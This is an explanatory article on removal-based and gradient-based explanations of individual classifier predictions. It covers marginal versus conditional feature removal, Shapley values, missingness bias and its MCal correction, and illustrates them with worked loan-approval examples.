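# Removal-based explanations of model predictions: sufficient and necessary feature sets, and how they differ from gradient methods

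## Explaining one prediction by its input features

A classifier is a program that takes a description of something and assigns it to a class. The parts of the description are called features. A lender's classifier sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals, and its features are the columns in a table of applicants, such as income, debts and age. A spam filter sorts messages into wanted and unwanted, and its features are words. An image classifier picks a label such as "dog" for a photograph, and its features are pixels or square patches of pixels. Most modern classifiers learn from data how to combine features, and few people could work out the method they learn by reading the numbers inside the model.

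Many classifiers first compute a score for a class, often a probability, and then turn it into a decision, the class they output, for instance by comparing the score with a threshold. Changing a feature can change the score without changing the decision. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes a toy classifier for university admissions with four yes/no features: work experience, first-time application, a passed entrance exam and a good grade average. The classifier admits anyone whose computed probability of admission is at least 0.50. An applicant with all four features gets 0.9971. Changing the grade average to "no" lowers the probability to 0.5642, but the applicant is still admitted. Whether grades made a difference for this applicant therefore depends on whether we are explaining the score or the decision.

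An explanation therefore has to specify whether it is about the predicted class or the model's confidence, even when it comes with a mathematical proof. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that the guarantees of one family of such explanations cover the predicted class but not how confident the model is across the inputs they apply to.

### The question and the forms an answer can take

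Explaining one prediction by its input features means identifying which features of the input led to the model's output. A refused loan applicant might want such an explanation, and so might a court trying to assign responsibility for the refusal. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, separate this question about the model from the question of what causes what in the world, which is much harder to answer from data. For example, having a guarantor may get an application approved without making the borrower more likely to repay, and an explanation of the classifier covers only the guarantor's effect on approval.

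One way to test whether a feature contributed to a prediction is to remove it and see how the output changes. Covert and colleagues call such methods removal-based explanations and identified 26 of them, several very widely used. They define each method by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarizes the results. The results need summarizing because a model with *d* features has 2^*d* subsets of features that one could keep (Covert and Lee, 2022, *Removal-based explanations*). Four features give 16 subsets and thirty give more than a billion, which is too many results for anyone to read.

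Researchers call an explanation of a single prediction a local explanation. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across a whole dataset, or across every input it could receive. The two can differ considerably. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy. Few applicants have one, so the bankruptcy column may explain little of the model's behaviour across the dataset, but for an applicant who has one, it may account for the entire refusal. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction for sets of features. A set is a local explanation if it determines the prediction for one input whatever values the other features take, and a global explanation only if it does so for every possible input.

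A local explanation is usually either an attribution or a set of features. An attribution gives every feature a score, such as 0.4 for income, 0.1 for debt and 0 for postcode, while a set would just list income and debt. Covert and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off between completeness and simplicity. An attribution grades each feature's influence, whereas a set only shows which features are included, but the extra detail can make an attribution harder to understand. Covert and colleagues cite a user study in which people had more trouble understanding the charts of SHAP, a popular attribution method, than simpler explanations. They also cite psychological research in which people reported more satisfaction with explanations that had fewer causes. Satisfaction is rather weak evidence, since a short explanation can please its reader and still mislead.

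Sets can also show that two features matter only together. Some models respond to combinations, such as a steady income together with low debt, which a list with one number per feature cannot represent. However, a set does not show when one of its features moved the score far more than another.

### Notation

The input x is a list of feature values, and the model f gives the class of interest a score f(x). The model predicts that class when f(x) is at least a threshold τ. For a set S of features to keep, x_S is the input x with every feature outside S removed. If S contains all the features, x_S is x, and if S is empty, x_S has none of the original information.

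*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) uses these symbols in the same way. Covert and colleagues use x_S slightly differently, for the kept values alone, and write F(x_S) for the output a method assigns to them.

Comparing f(x_S) with f(x) shows how a removal changed the score, and checking whether f(x_S) is still at or above τ shows whether it changed the decision. "Removed" features are actually replaced with other values, because most models cannot run with a gap in the input. There are many possible replacements, and the simplest is zero.

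### A loan decision with four features

Consider a lender that approves an application if

(A and B) or C

where A is a steady income, B is low debt and C is a guarantor. The application form also records D, the applicant's postcode, which plays no part in the rule. Each feature has the value 1 or 0, with D standing for whether the postcode lies in some particular district. Let f(x) be 1 when the rule holds and 0 when it does not, and put the threshold at 0.5. The score and the decision then always move together, which keeps the example simple.

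The applicant has all four features, so x = (1, 1, 1, 1), and the lender approves. Removing a feature sets its value to 0. The results below show the effect of removing one feature and keeping the other three.

| Removed | Kept set S | x_S | A and B | C | f(x_S) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | {A, B, C, D} | (1, 1, 1, 1) | holds | holds | 1 | approve |
| A | {B, C, D} | (0, 1, 1, 1) | fails | holds | 1 | approve |
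| B | {A, C, D} | (1, 0, 1, 1) | fails | holds | 1 | approve |
| C | {A, B, D} | (1, 1, 0, 1) | holds | fails | 1 | approve |
| D | {A, B, C} | (1, 1, 1, 0) | holds | holds | 1 | approve |

Removing any single feature leaves the prediction unchanged, so by this test alone, neither the guarantor nor the postcode matters.

The lender's rule depends on A, B and C but not on D, even though all four look alike when removed one at a time from this applicant. The lender approves ten of the 16 possible applicants. If we fix A, B and D in each of the eight possible ways and switch C between 1 and 0, the decision changes in six of the eight cases, all except the two in which A and B both hold. Switching A changes the decision in two of eight cases, those with low debt and no guarantor. By symmetry, switching B also changes it in two. Switching D never changes it.

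The difficulty is that this applicant qualifies in two separate ways. Without the guarantor, income and low debt are still enough for approval; without the income, the guarantor is enough. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), called this a plurality of causes. He wrote that an effect may really come from a certain cause "and yet be perfectly capable of being produced without it". Mill also saw that we learn more from removing a circumstance when the effect disappears than when it stays. If the effect disappears and all else stays the same, the circumstance was the cause in that instance, or an indispensable part of it, even if other causes could produce the effect elsewhere. If the effect stays, the circumstance may have been irrelevant, like the postcode, or other causes may have been enough without it, as with the guarantor.

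The admissions classifier of Shih and colleagues behaves similarly, so the pattern does not depend on the yes/no form of the loan rule. An applicant with all four features is still admitted if any one of them is changed to "no", but the classifier's probability score falls by very unequal amounts. It drops from 0.9971 to 0.6105 without work experience and to 0.5642 without the grade average, but only to 0.9732 if the applicant has applied before and to 0.9890 if they failed the entrance exam. A score can therefore show differences between features that the decision does not. In the loan example it shows none, because f(x_S) is 1 in every row of the table.

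### Gradients

Another common approach uses the gradient instead of removing features. The gradient of f at x gives, for each feature, the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. If the score is 3u + v² and the input has u = 1 and v = 3, the gradient is (3, 6). Raising u by 0.01 adds 0.03 to the score, and raising v by 0.01 adds about 0.06.

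*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) proposed using the gradient itself as the explanation. For a two-class classifier, this is the gradient of the predicted probability at the given input. Entries far from zero mark the influential features, and the sign of each entry gives the direction of the influence. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the idea to image classifiers, where one backward pass yields the gradient for every pixel. The resulting picture, called a saliency map, is brightest where the gradient is largest. The method is still standard teaching material. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one where a small change would affect the prediction most.

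Gradient and removal methods both assess each feature, but they measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a feature that remains present, whereas removing a feature is usually a large change. The loan rule's features can only be 0 or 1, so no tiny change is possible until someone extends the rule to the values in between.

### Where the idea came from

People tested causes by removal long before machine learning. Mill's method of difference compares two cases that agree in every circumstance except one. If the effect occurs only in the case that has this circumstance, the circumstance is the cause or a necessary part of it. Covert and colleagues identify feature removal with this method and note that earlier work on explaining models had overlooked the connection. Image researchers turned to removal because they worried that a network might be recognising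 an object's surroundings instead of the object. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013, published 2014), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position, a procedure now called occlusion. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and when it hid the face but left a ball in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In 2018 Shih and colleagues used logic to define prime-implicant explanations, which are minimal sets of features that, once fixed, guarantee the same decision whatever values the other features take. In 2019 Carter and colleagues introduced sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of features whose values keep the score at or above the threshold when a mask, typically the average value, replaces all the other features. *Necessary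 or Sufficient?* (2026) keeps and removes single features to check whether the ones a language model cites as its reasons actually drove its output.

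## What it means to remove a feature

Most models cannot run with part of the input missing, so finding out what a model would do without a feature requires simulating its absence. There are many ways to do this, and the choice of method can change which features appear to matter, even for the same model and input.

### The three choices

Covert and colleagues define a method by three choices, the first of which is how to remove features. This choice amounts to building a function that takes an input and a set S of features to keep. They call this a subset function and require that its output not depend on the values of the removed features. For example, two applicants with the same values for every feature in S must get the same output, even if their other features differ. If the function also returns f(x) when S contains every feature, it is an extension of the original model f.

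The second choice is which model behaviour to measure. Most of the 26 methods measure the score for a single input. Others measure the loss, which quantifies how wrong a prediction is, either for one input or across a dataset. The score shows whether a feature raised or lowered the output, while the loss shows whether the feature made the prediction more accurate. A few methods compare the output on the kept features with the output on the full input, so the result does not depend on whether the model was right.

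The third choice is how to summarize the results for the different sets S. A method might remove each feature on its own, search for a small set that keeps the score high, or compute Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every possible order of adding the features. Five methods show how the choices combine.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | a fixed value | score for one input | remove one feature or patch at a time |
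| KernelSHAP | values from the dataset | score for one input | Shapley values |
| Permutation test | values from the dataset | loss across the dataset | remove one feature at a time |
| Meaningful Perturbations | blurring | score for one input | a small set whose removal lowers the score |
| L2X | a second model that accepts gaps | loss relative to the full output | the best set of a given size |

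Any way of removing features can be combined with any model behaviour to explain and any way of summarizing the results. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods by recombining these choices. IME, QII, SHAP, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, which are among the best-known methods, differ only in what they substitute for the removed features. They all explain the model's score for one input and summarize it with Shapley values.

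### Fixed values

Let r be an input that supplies replacement values, and write x[S, r] for the composite input that has x's values on the features in S and r's values on all the others. Let v(S) be the score a method assigns when it keeps S. The simplest removal uses one fixed baseline r for everything:

v(S) = f(x[S, r])

The x_S of the previous section is x[S, r] with r set to all zeros. Other baselines include grey pixels for images and column averages for tables.

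Using a fixed value takes only one run of the model for each set S, but the value is never quite neutral. In the loan data, a zero for income means that the applicant has no steady income, which counts against them, rather than that their income is unknown. The average does not help much either. If half of all applicants have a steady income, the average is 0.5, a value that no applicant can have and that the lender's rule does not cover. In a photograph, black is a real colour, so setting pixels to zero has no effect on those that were already black. A classifier that recognises a black cat by its fur would therefore seem not to need the fur. In *Evaluating XAI*, a set of lecture slides, Covert and Lee (2022) conclude that there is "likely no good default value".

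*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, to show that the credit each feature gets depends on the baseline. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the two features share the credit equally. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, the second feature gets all the credit, because the first has the same value in the input and the baseline. Each result is correct for its baseline.

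Some image methods remove a region by blurring it. The blurred pixels keep some information from the original ones, so a large, smooth object such as a mountain is still visible. Covert and colleagues therefore argue that blurring does not fully remove a feature, since the output still depends on the original values. They raise the same objection to the tabular version of LIME, a popular attribution method. When LIME removes a categorical feature, it draws a replacement from the values that the feature did *not* have. A yes/no feature has only one such value, so LIME always replaces a yes with a no.

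### Draws from the data

Instead of one baseline, a method can use many and average the results. Marginal removal takes the replacement values from randomly chosen rows of the dataset:

v(S) = E[f(x[S, R])]

where R is a random row and E stands for the average. In practice, a program pastes the applicant's kept values into a few hundred other people's applications, runs the model on each, and averages the scores. KernelSHAP and permutation tests both work this way. The removed values keep their usual relations to one another, because they come from the same row, but they have no relation to the kept values. An applicant's age of 19 may end up next to someone else's thirty years of employment.

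Two variants break more of the relationships between features. QII draws each removed value from a different row, which also breaks the relationships among the removed features. The 2010 version of IME ignores the dataset and draws every value uniformly from the feature's range. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley-based explanations in high-stakes settings, notes that drawing each feature separately makes unrealistic inputs more common, though the analysts in its study rated this variant the clearest.

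Conditional removal averages only over inputs that match the kept values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X agrees with x on S]

If the kept features are an age of 19 and a low income, the replacement values come from young applicants with low incomes. This avoids most absurd combinations, but it requires knowing how the removed features are distributed for every possible set of kept values. The obvious estimate is an average over the dataset rows that match the kept values. There are usually plenty of matching rows with four yes/no columns, but with thirty columns, or with incomes recorded to the cent, the only match may be the applicant's own row.

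Researchers have tried many approximations. Some average over similar rather than identical rows, and others assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. FIDO-CA, an image method, fills in the missing region with a generative model. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pretrained on tabular data.

Marginal removal and average-value baselines also approximate conditional removal, though only roughly. If the features are independent, the kept values give no information about the others, so the conditional average equals the marginal one. If the model is also linear, its average score over many replacements equals its score for the average replacement, so one run with column averages is enough. Covert and colleagues point out that both assumptions rarely hold for the complex models that people want explained.

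### Models that accept gaps

A different approach is to train a model that can cope with missing values. INVASE hides features during training and puts zeros in their place, so that the model learns to treat a zero as a gap. L2X and REAL-X leave the original model f alone and train a second model g, called a surrogate, to reproduce f's output when some features are hidden:

v(S) = g(x[S, m])

where m marks a value as missing. Training picks the g that makes the average of (g(x[S, m]) − f(x))² as small as possible over many inputs and many hidden sets. For any given kept values, the number with the smallest average squared distance to a collection of scores is their mean. A perfectly trained surrogate therefore returns the mean of f over all inputs with those kept values, which is exactly the conditional average.

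The result holds only if training chooses which features to hide independently of the input. L2X chooses them based on the input, so the pattern of hidden features can carry information about their values, and Covert and colleagues warn that its surrogate may not approximate f faithfully. REAL-X changes the training to address this problem.

One can also train a separate model f_S for each set of kept features, and let

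v(S) = f_S(the values of x on S)

One way to remove features is to train a separate model for every subset of them, as the original version of IME did in 2009. Each model receives exactly the features it was trained on, so removing features never produces an unfamiliar input. But twenty features already require more than a million models. Leave-one-covariate-out trains only one extra model per feature.

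Retraining also produces a different model from the one being explained. If a lender's model relies on income, a model trained without the income column will learn to rely on whatever correlates with income, perhaps the applicant's rent. The new model's accuracy shows how much information about repayment the other columns contain, not what the lender's model would do without income.

### Every value in the domain

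Finally, one can consider every value that the removed features could take, and look at the worst case instead of the average:

v(S) = the lowest f(x[S, r]) over all allowed r

If this lowest score is at or above τ, no values of the removed features can change the decision. The prime-implicant explanations of Shih and colleagues use this kind of removal, but none of the 26 methods in Covert and colleagues' survey do.

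Finding the worst case requires only a list of the allowed values, not data. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) uses the same idea to define when a function ignores a feature. The function ignores it if the largest difference in output, over all pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature, is zero. The drawback is that a single odd combination of values is enough to break a guarantee, even if no real applicant has ever had it.

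The loan rule shows how much these removals can differ. The applicant is again (1, 1, 1, 1), and we average over all values with equal probability.

| Kept set S | Zeros | Ones | Average over all values | Lowest over all values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.625 | 0 |
| {D} | 0 | 1 | 0.625 | 0 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {C} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A baseline of ones is useless for this applicant because it replaces ones with ones. A baseline of zeros gives the same result as the worst case, but only because zero is the least favourable value for each feature under this rule. If a rule counted some feature against the applicant, the two methods could give different results.

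In the average column, the value with every feature removed is 0.625, because the lender approves ten of the 16 possible applicants. This is above the threshold τ = 0.5, so a method that compared the average with τ would report that the approval holds when every feature is removed, even though the lender rejects the other six applicants. An average above the threshold is therefore a much weaker result than a decision that holds for every replacement.

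### An unused feature with a useful twin

Marginal and conditional removal differ most when features are correlated. Suppose a second lender approves all applicants with a steady income (A) and no others, so f(x) = A. The form also records whether the applicant has a savings account (E), which the model ignores. Among 100 past applicants, 45 have both, 45 have neither, 5 have only the income and 5 have only the account.

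The new applicant has both a steady income (A) and a savings account (E). If both features are removed, the average score is 0.5, since half of all applicants have a steady income. If A is kept, the score is 1 whether or not E is kept. The two removal methods give different scores only when E is kept and A is removed. Marginal removal draws A from all 100 applicants and gets 0.5. Conditional removal draws A from the 50 applicants who have a savings account, 45 of whom have a steady income, and gets 0.9.

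| Kept | Marginal score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under marginal removal, adding E (the savings account) never changes the score, so E has a Shapley value of 0 and A has a value of 0.5. Under conditional removal, adding E to the empty set raises the score by 0.4, but adding it to A doesn't change the score. Averaging over the two orders gives E a Shapley value of 0.2 and A a value of 0.3.

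The example adapts one from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). In the original, the two features always agree, and the unused feature gets 0.25, the same as the only feature the model uses.

Conditional removal also makes income look less important than it is to this model. Removing income (A) while keeping the savings account (E) lowers the score by 0.5 under marginal removal but by only 0.1 under conditional removal, because the savings account predicts the missing income so well. With a threshold of 0.8, the savings account alone would then be enough to keep the prediction, even though the model never uses it. The choice of removal method can therefore change which features a set-based explanation includes, as well as the size of an attribution.

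The same thing happens with real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict whether people in a US health survey would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal removal gave body mass index no credit. Because body mass index is correlated with the other features, conditional removal gave it some credit, and gave the other features less than they had received when body mass index was left out of the explanation.

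### The case for conditional removal

Covert and colleagues argue from probability theory. A classifier's score is usually an estimate of a probability, such as the probability that a borrower will repay given everything on the form. It is then natural to read v(S) as the probability of repayment given only the features in S. But these probabilities are not free to take any values. Once we know the model's score for every complete input, and how common each input is, the rules of probability leave only one possible value for each v(S):

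v(S) = the sum over all r of P(r | kept values) × f(x[S, r])

This is conditional removal. In the example, nine in ten applicants with a savings account have a steady income, and the model gives those with a steady income a score of 1. If these scores are probabilities, the probability for a randomly chosen account holder must be 0.9, so the marginal figure of 0.5 is inconsistent with either the model or the data.

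The proof is sound, but it shows that conditional removal is the only consistent extension of a model *for a given distribution of inputs*. Covert and colleagues show that several other removals are consistent with other distributions. Drawing each feature separately is consistent with a distribution in which all features are independent, and using a fixed baseline is consistent with one in which every input equals the baseline. So conditional removal follows from the axioms only if we also require the distribution of the real data, which seems sensible if v(S) is meant to describe real applicants.

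The advantage of conditional removal is that its results have a clear meaning. If the model is as accurate as any model could be, v(S) is the true probability of the predicted class given the kept features, and changes in v(S) measure how much each feature reveals about the outcome. No real model is that accurate, so in practice this interpretation is approximate.

### The case for marginal removal

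Janzing and colleagues had argued the opposite a year earlier, in response to SHAP. SHAP's creators had defined removal as conditional, found it hard to compute, and used marginal removal in their software as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the software with closer approximations of the conditional average. Janzing and colleagues argued that this made the software worse, because marginal removal was the right definition all along.

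Their argument turns on the difference between seeing and setting. If we *see* that an applicant has a savings account, we learn something about the applicant's income. If we *set* the savings-account field to "yes", by typing it into the form, we learn nothing about the income, and the income field does not change. Explaining a model means asking how its output depends on its inputs, which is a question about setting them. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who writes do(...) for setting a variable,

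E[output | do(inputs in S = x's values)] = E[f(x[S, R])]

The right-hand side is marginal removal. Setting some of the inputs leaves the others with their usual joint distribution.

Janzing and colleagues' argument doesn't require knowing how income, savings and age cause one another, because they separate the applicant's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. The numbers cause the output, whatever causes what in the applicant's life. This separation also means that marginal removal doesn't show what would happen if an applicant actually opened a savings account.

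Janzing and colleagues also compared marginal and conditional removal on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion recordings. They defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, and found that marginal removal came closer to it. This is weak evidence for marginal removal, because that definition is the formula for the marginal Shapley value in a linear model, and a supporter of conditional removal would reject it.

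### Which question each one answers

The two sides are largely answering different questions. Marginal removal shows what the model does when its inputs are set to particular values, while conditional removal shows what score to expect when only certain features are known. In the example, the savings account has no effect on the score, but it is good evidence of what the score will be.

Raskutti and colleagues make this precise by defining several kinds of irrelevance. A feature can be irrelevant because the function never uses it, because it is statistically independent of the outcome, or because it adds nothing once all the other features are known. Whether the savings account matters depends on which sense is meant. If the outcome is the lender's decision, the account is irrelevant in the first and third senses but not in the second.

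Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, concluded that the choice should depend on the application. They argued for marginal removal using the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. They then set up to ten top-ranked features to their averages, one after another, and tracked the predicted odds of default, which fell much faster under the marginal ranking.

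This result was close to guaranteed because the model was a logistic regression, for which the marginal Shapley value, computed on the log odds, equals the change from setting a feature to its average. Covert and Lee warn more generally that a test that removes features in one way favours explanations that remove them in the same way. Still, the test matches what a rejected applicant might ask about the model, and a ranking that gave credit to the savings account would lead the applicant to try to change something the model doesn't use.

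Chen and colleagues tested conditional removal on a problem from cancer research. Using gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model to predict it. Such a model tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest, sometimes including the gene that affects the response. Conditional removal spreads credit across the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. Giving credit to genes the model doesn't use is helpful to a biologist deciding which genes to test next, because the biologist wants to understand the disease rather than this particular model.

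The researchers got a similar benefit by training a different linear model that itself spreads weight across correlated genes, which let marginal removal recover more of the true genes too. Training that model took seconds, whereas the estimates for conditional removal had taken six hours.

Giving credit to features the model doesn't use can also help an auditor. A lender may drop a sensitive column, such as ethnicity, but keep others that are proxies for it. Marginal removal would then assign ethnicity no influence, which is correct for the model's computation but may not answer the auditor's question. Chen and colleagues note that conditional removal can reveal the indirect dependence, although simpler checks of the correlations can too.

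Covert and colleagues accept that marginal removal may suit people who want to know how a model calculates its predictions, so the disagreement on this point is smaller than the papers' titles and theorems suggest. The remaining disagreement is about the drawbacks of each method. Conditional removal depends on an estimate of the data distribution that may be poor, while marginal removal runs the model on combinations of values that may never have appeared in its training data.

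Researchers have not settled on a default. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes marginal removal as dominant in recent work and in the most widely used software. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, published the same month, describes conditional removal as standard. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), Gnasso, who works on the conditional version, writes that the choice "is not a settled matter" and that the two versions measure different quantities. He also notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the variant of SHAP for decision trees, use marginal removal by default. Many people who publish such explanations have therefore chosen a version without knowing it, which is a good reason for Sarpong and Commey's advice that authors always state which one they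 computed.

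## Whether a model's answer to an altered input can be trusted

Most ways of removing features involve running the model on an altered input, and many papers object to this. Replacing part of an input produces something unlike the training data, which researchers call an off-distribution or out-of-distribution input. Training shapes a model's output only for inputs like those in the training data, so the output on an altered input could be almost anything. If the output changes, we therefore can't tell whether the cause was the missing information or the unusual input that replaced it.

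### Are altered inputs really unfamiliar?

Altered inputs can still resemble the training data. The loan form allows only 16 different applications, and a lender with enough past applicants has probably seen them all. Setting C to 0, for example, produces an applicant without a guarantor. Conditional removal also avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs if the estimate of the data distribution is good. This problem matters most for images and text, where a grey square or a missing word rarely occurs in the training data.

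Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, measured the effect for text. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random in five ways, and treated lost accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar input. Accuracy fell least when words were hidden from the model's attention mechanism or replaced with the placeholder used in its pretraining. Replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to ten points more on a film-review task. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model, and averaging over them, regularly gave accuracy more than ten points below that of the best method.

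That last result is odd, because filled-in sentences should look the most natural. Accuracy may be a poor measure here. If "dull" fills the blank in "the film was ___", a model that answers "negative" has classified an ordinary sentence correctly, but its answer counts as an error if the original label was positive.

A model's output on an unfamiliar input can be arbitrary, as in a case Hase and colleagues describe. Suppose we train BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explain a prediction by replacing the word with a placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in the sentiment data, so its score depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. Yet every explanation of this model compares the original score with the placeholder's score.

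### Blacked-out patches

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that replacing patches of an image pushes a model's predictions in a consistent direction, an error they called missingness bias. They compared two networks of similar size trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and needs a complete picture to run. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. A transformer can process any number of tokens, so the researchers deleted tokens for ViT-S and painted the patches black for ResNet-50.

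Patches were removed from 10,000 images in three orders: at random, most salient first and least salient first. ResNet-50's saliency map was used as a rough guide to salience for both networks.

When half of each image was blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its new predictions mostly had little to do with the original class. It classified one image of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. ViT-S classified the same altered images as "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once, and it generally kept its original predictions even when large parts of the image were missing.

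A photograph covered in black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so ResNet-50's error in labeling it as one isn't arbitrary. A consistent error may be worse for an explanation than a random one, because averaging over many removals won't cancel it.

The least-salient-first result suggests that the black squares themselves changed the predictions, but doesn't prove it, because a saliency map can miss patches that the network uses. Retraining gives better evidence. A new ResNet-50 trained on images with half the patches blacked out kept its predictions for much longer as patches were removed, so the remaining pixels must have held enough information for a good answer, which the standard network failed to use.

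Other replacement colours gave nearly the same results as black. Blurring reduced the bias, but it also removes less information. ViT-S still did far better than ResNet-50 when patches were painted black instead of tokens being deleted, though not as well as with deletion. Much of the difference therefore comes from the network rather than from the cleaner removal.

Jain and colleagues then tested how the bias affects LIME, which switches off random combinations of patches, fits a linear model to the resulting scores, and uses that model's weights as the explanation. They ran LIME with eight replacement colours and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the rankings agreed little better than random ones. For ViT-S they agreed perfectly, but only because patches were removed by deleting their tokens, which involves no colour.

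They also removed the top-ranked patches to see how quickly the prediction changed. They tried four rankings for each network: its own LIME explanation, that of an identical network trained from a different random seed, that of the other architecture, and a random ranking. On ResNet-50, all four changed the prediction at about the same rate. On ViT-S, its own explanation changed the prediction fastest, followed by that of the network trained from a different seed, while the other two had little effect. After ResNet-50 was retrained with missing patches, its own explanation also changed the prediction fastest.

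The failure on the standard ResNet-50 is hard to interpret. Black patches distort both LIME's ranking and the test of that ranking, so even a good explanation could fail the test.

### Correcting the bias at the output

People who want to explain a model often have no way to retrain it. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, proposed a much smaller repair, called MCal. It leaves the model frozen and corrects only its logits, the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities. If z is the list of logits, MCal replaces it with

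Wz + b

where W is a matrix and b adds a fixed amount to each class. To fit W and b, one removes random features from many inputs and trains the corrected output on each altered input to match the class the model predicted for the original. With m classes there are m² + m numbers to learn, which is only 20 for a brain-scan task with four classes. The training loss is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

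Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after removal. If p_k is the share of original inputs that the model puts in class k, and q_k is the share of altered inputs, then

bias = the sum over all classes k of q_k × log(q_k / p_k)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the shares are the same. If a model classifies 50% of the original scans as healthy but 80% of the altered ones, the bias is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19.

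The experiments covered eight medical datasets: three of images, two of exam questions and three of tables. The models were a vision transformer, the language model Llama 3.1 8B and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

| Dataset | Original model | Retrained | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| Breast cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |

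MCal left a third as much bias as retraining did on the chest X-rays and far less on the tabular breast cancer data, but about eleven times as much on the brain scans. The brain-scan figures come from an earlier anonymous draft of *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*.

The comparison is also somewhat uneven because MCal used a separate correction for each fraction of removed features (16 for images and ten for text and tables), while retraining produced one model, trained with each feature missing half the time. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single correction for all fractions typically does worse than retraining. Still, MCal takes far less computation than retraining, and it didn't reduce accuracy on the original inputs.

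Even transformers can give unreliable answers to altered inputs. The image model in these experiments, a vision transformer, classified a brain scan as healthy after the researchers blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. Hiding the patches from its attention, which is close to deleting tokens, lowered the bias on chest X-rays only from 0.170 to 0.150. Using XGBoost's built-in support for missing values raised the bias on the breast cancer table from 0.102 to 0.213.

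### Where does the bias arise?

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the output rather than a deep flaw in what the model represents. Their argument is reasonable because MCal takes only the logits as input, so it can't recover information about the image that the logits have lost. If it restores the right prediction, the logits for the altered image must still have distinguished the classes, and the alteration must have shifted those logits in a fairly regular way.

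However, the bias measure is weak evidence for this because it compares only class totals. Suppose a model classifies half of the original scans as healthy, and removing features flips every prediction. The model still classifies half of the altered scans as healthy, so the measured bias is zero. Similarly, adding a constant to the "tumour" logit can correct the totals without assigning the right patients to each class. Better evidence is that MCal raised accuracy on altered inputs, from 59% to 93% in a synthetic example with three classes.

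A distortion that can be corrected at the output may still have started earlier in the network. Black patches could disturb the earliest layers and still produce a regular shift in the logits. We also don't know whether such a simple correction would work for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the predicted class changed from flatworm to crossword puzzle. With a thousand classes, W and b contain about a million numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many classes.

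MCal also treats every changed prediction as an error, even though some changes are appropriate. If the removed patches contained the tumour, the model's predicted probability of a tumour should fall. The training loss partly allows for this. When the logits hold no useful evidence, the loss is smallest if the corrected probabilities equal the model's usual class frequencies, which is similar to what conditional removal would produce.

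Even when a model predicts the correct class for an altered input, the probability it gives may be misleading. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) show in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that models systematically give unreliable probabilities under the alterations that explanation methods use. This affects any explanation that compares a score with a threshold.

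### Sets that work as a code

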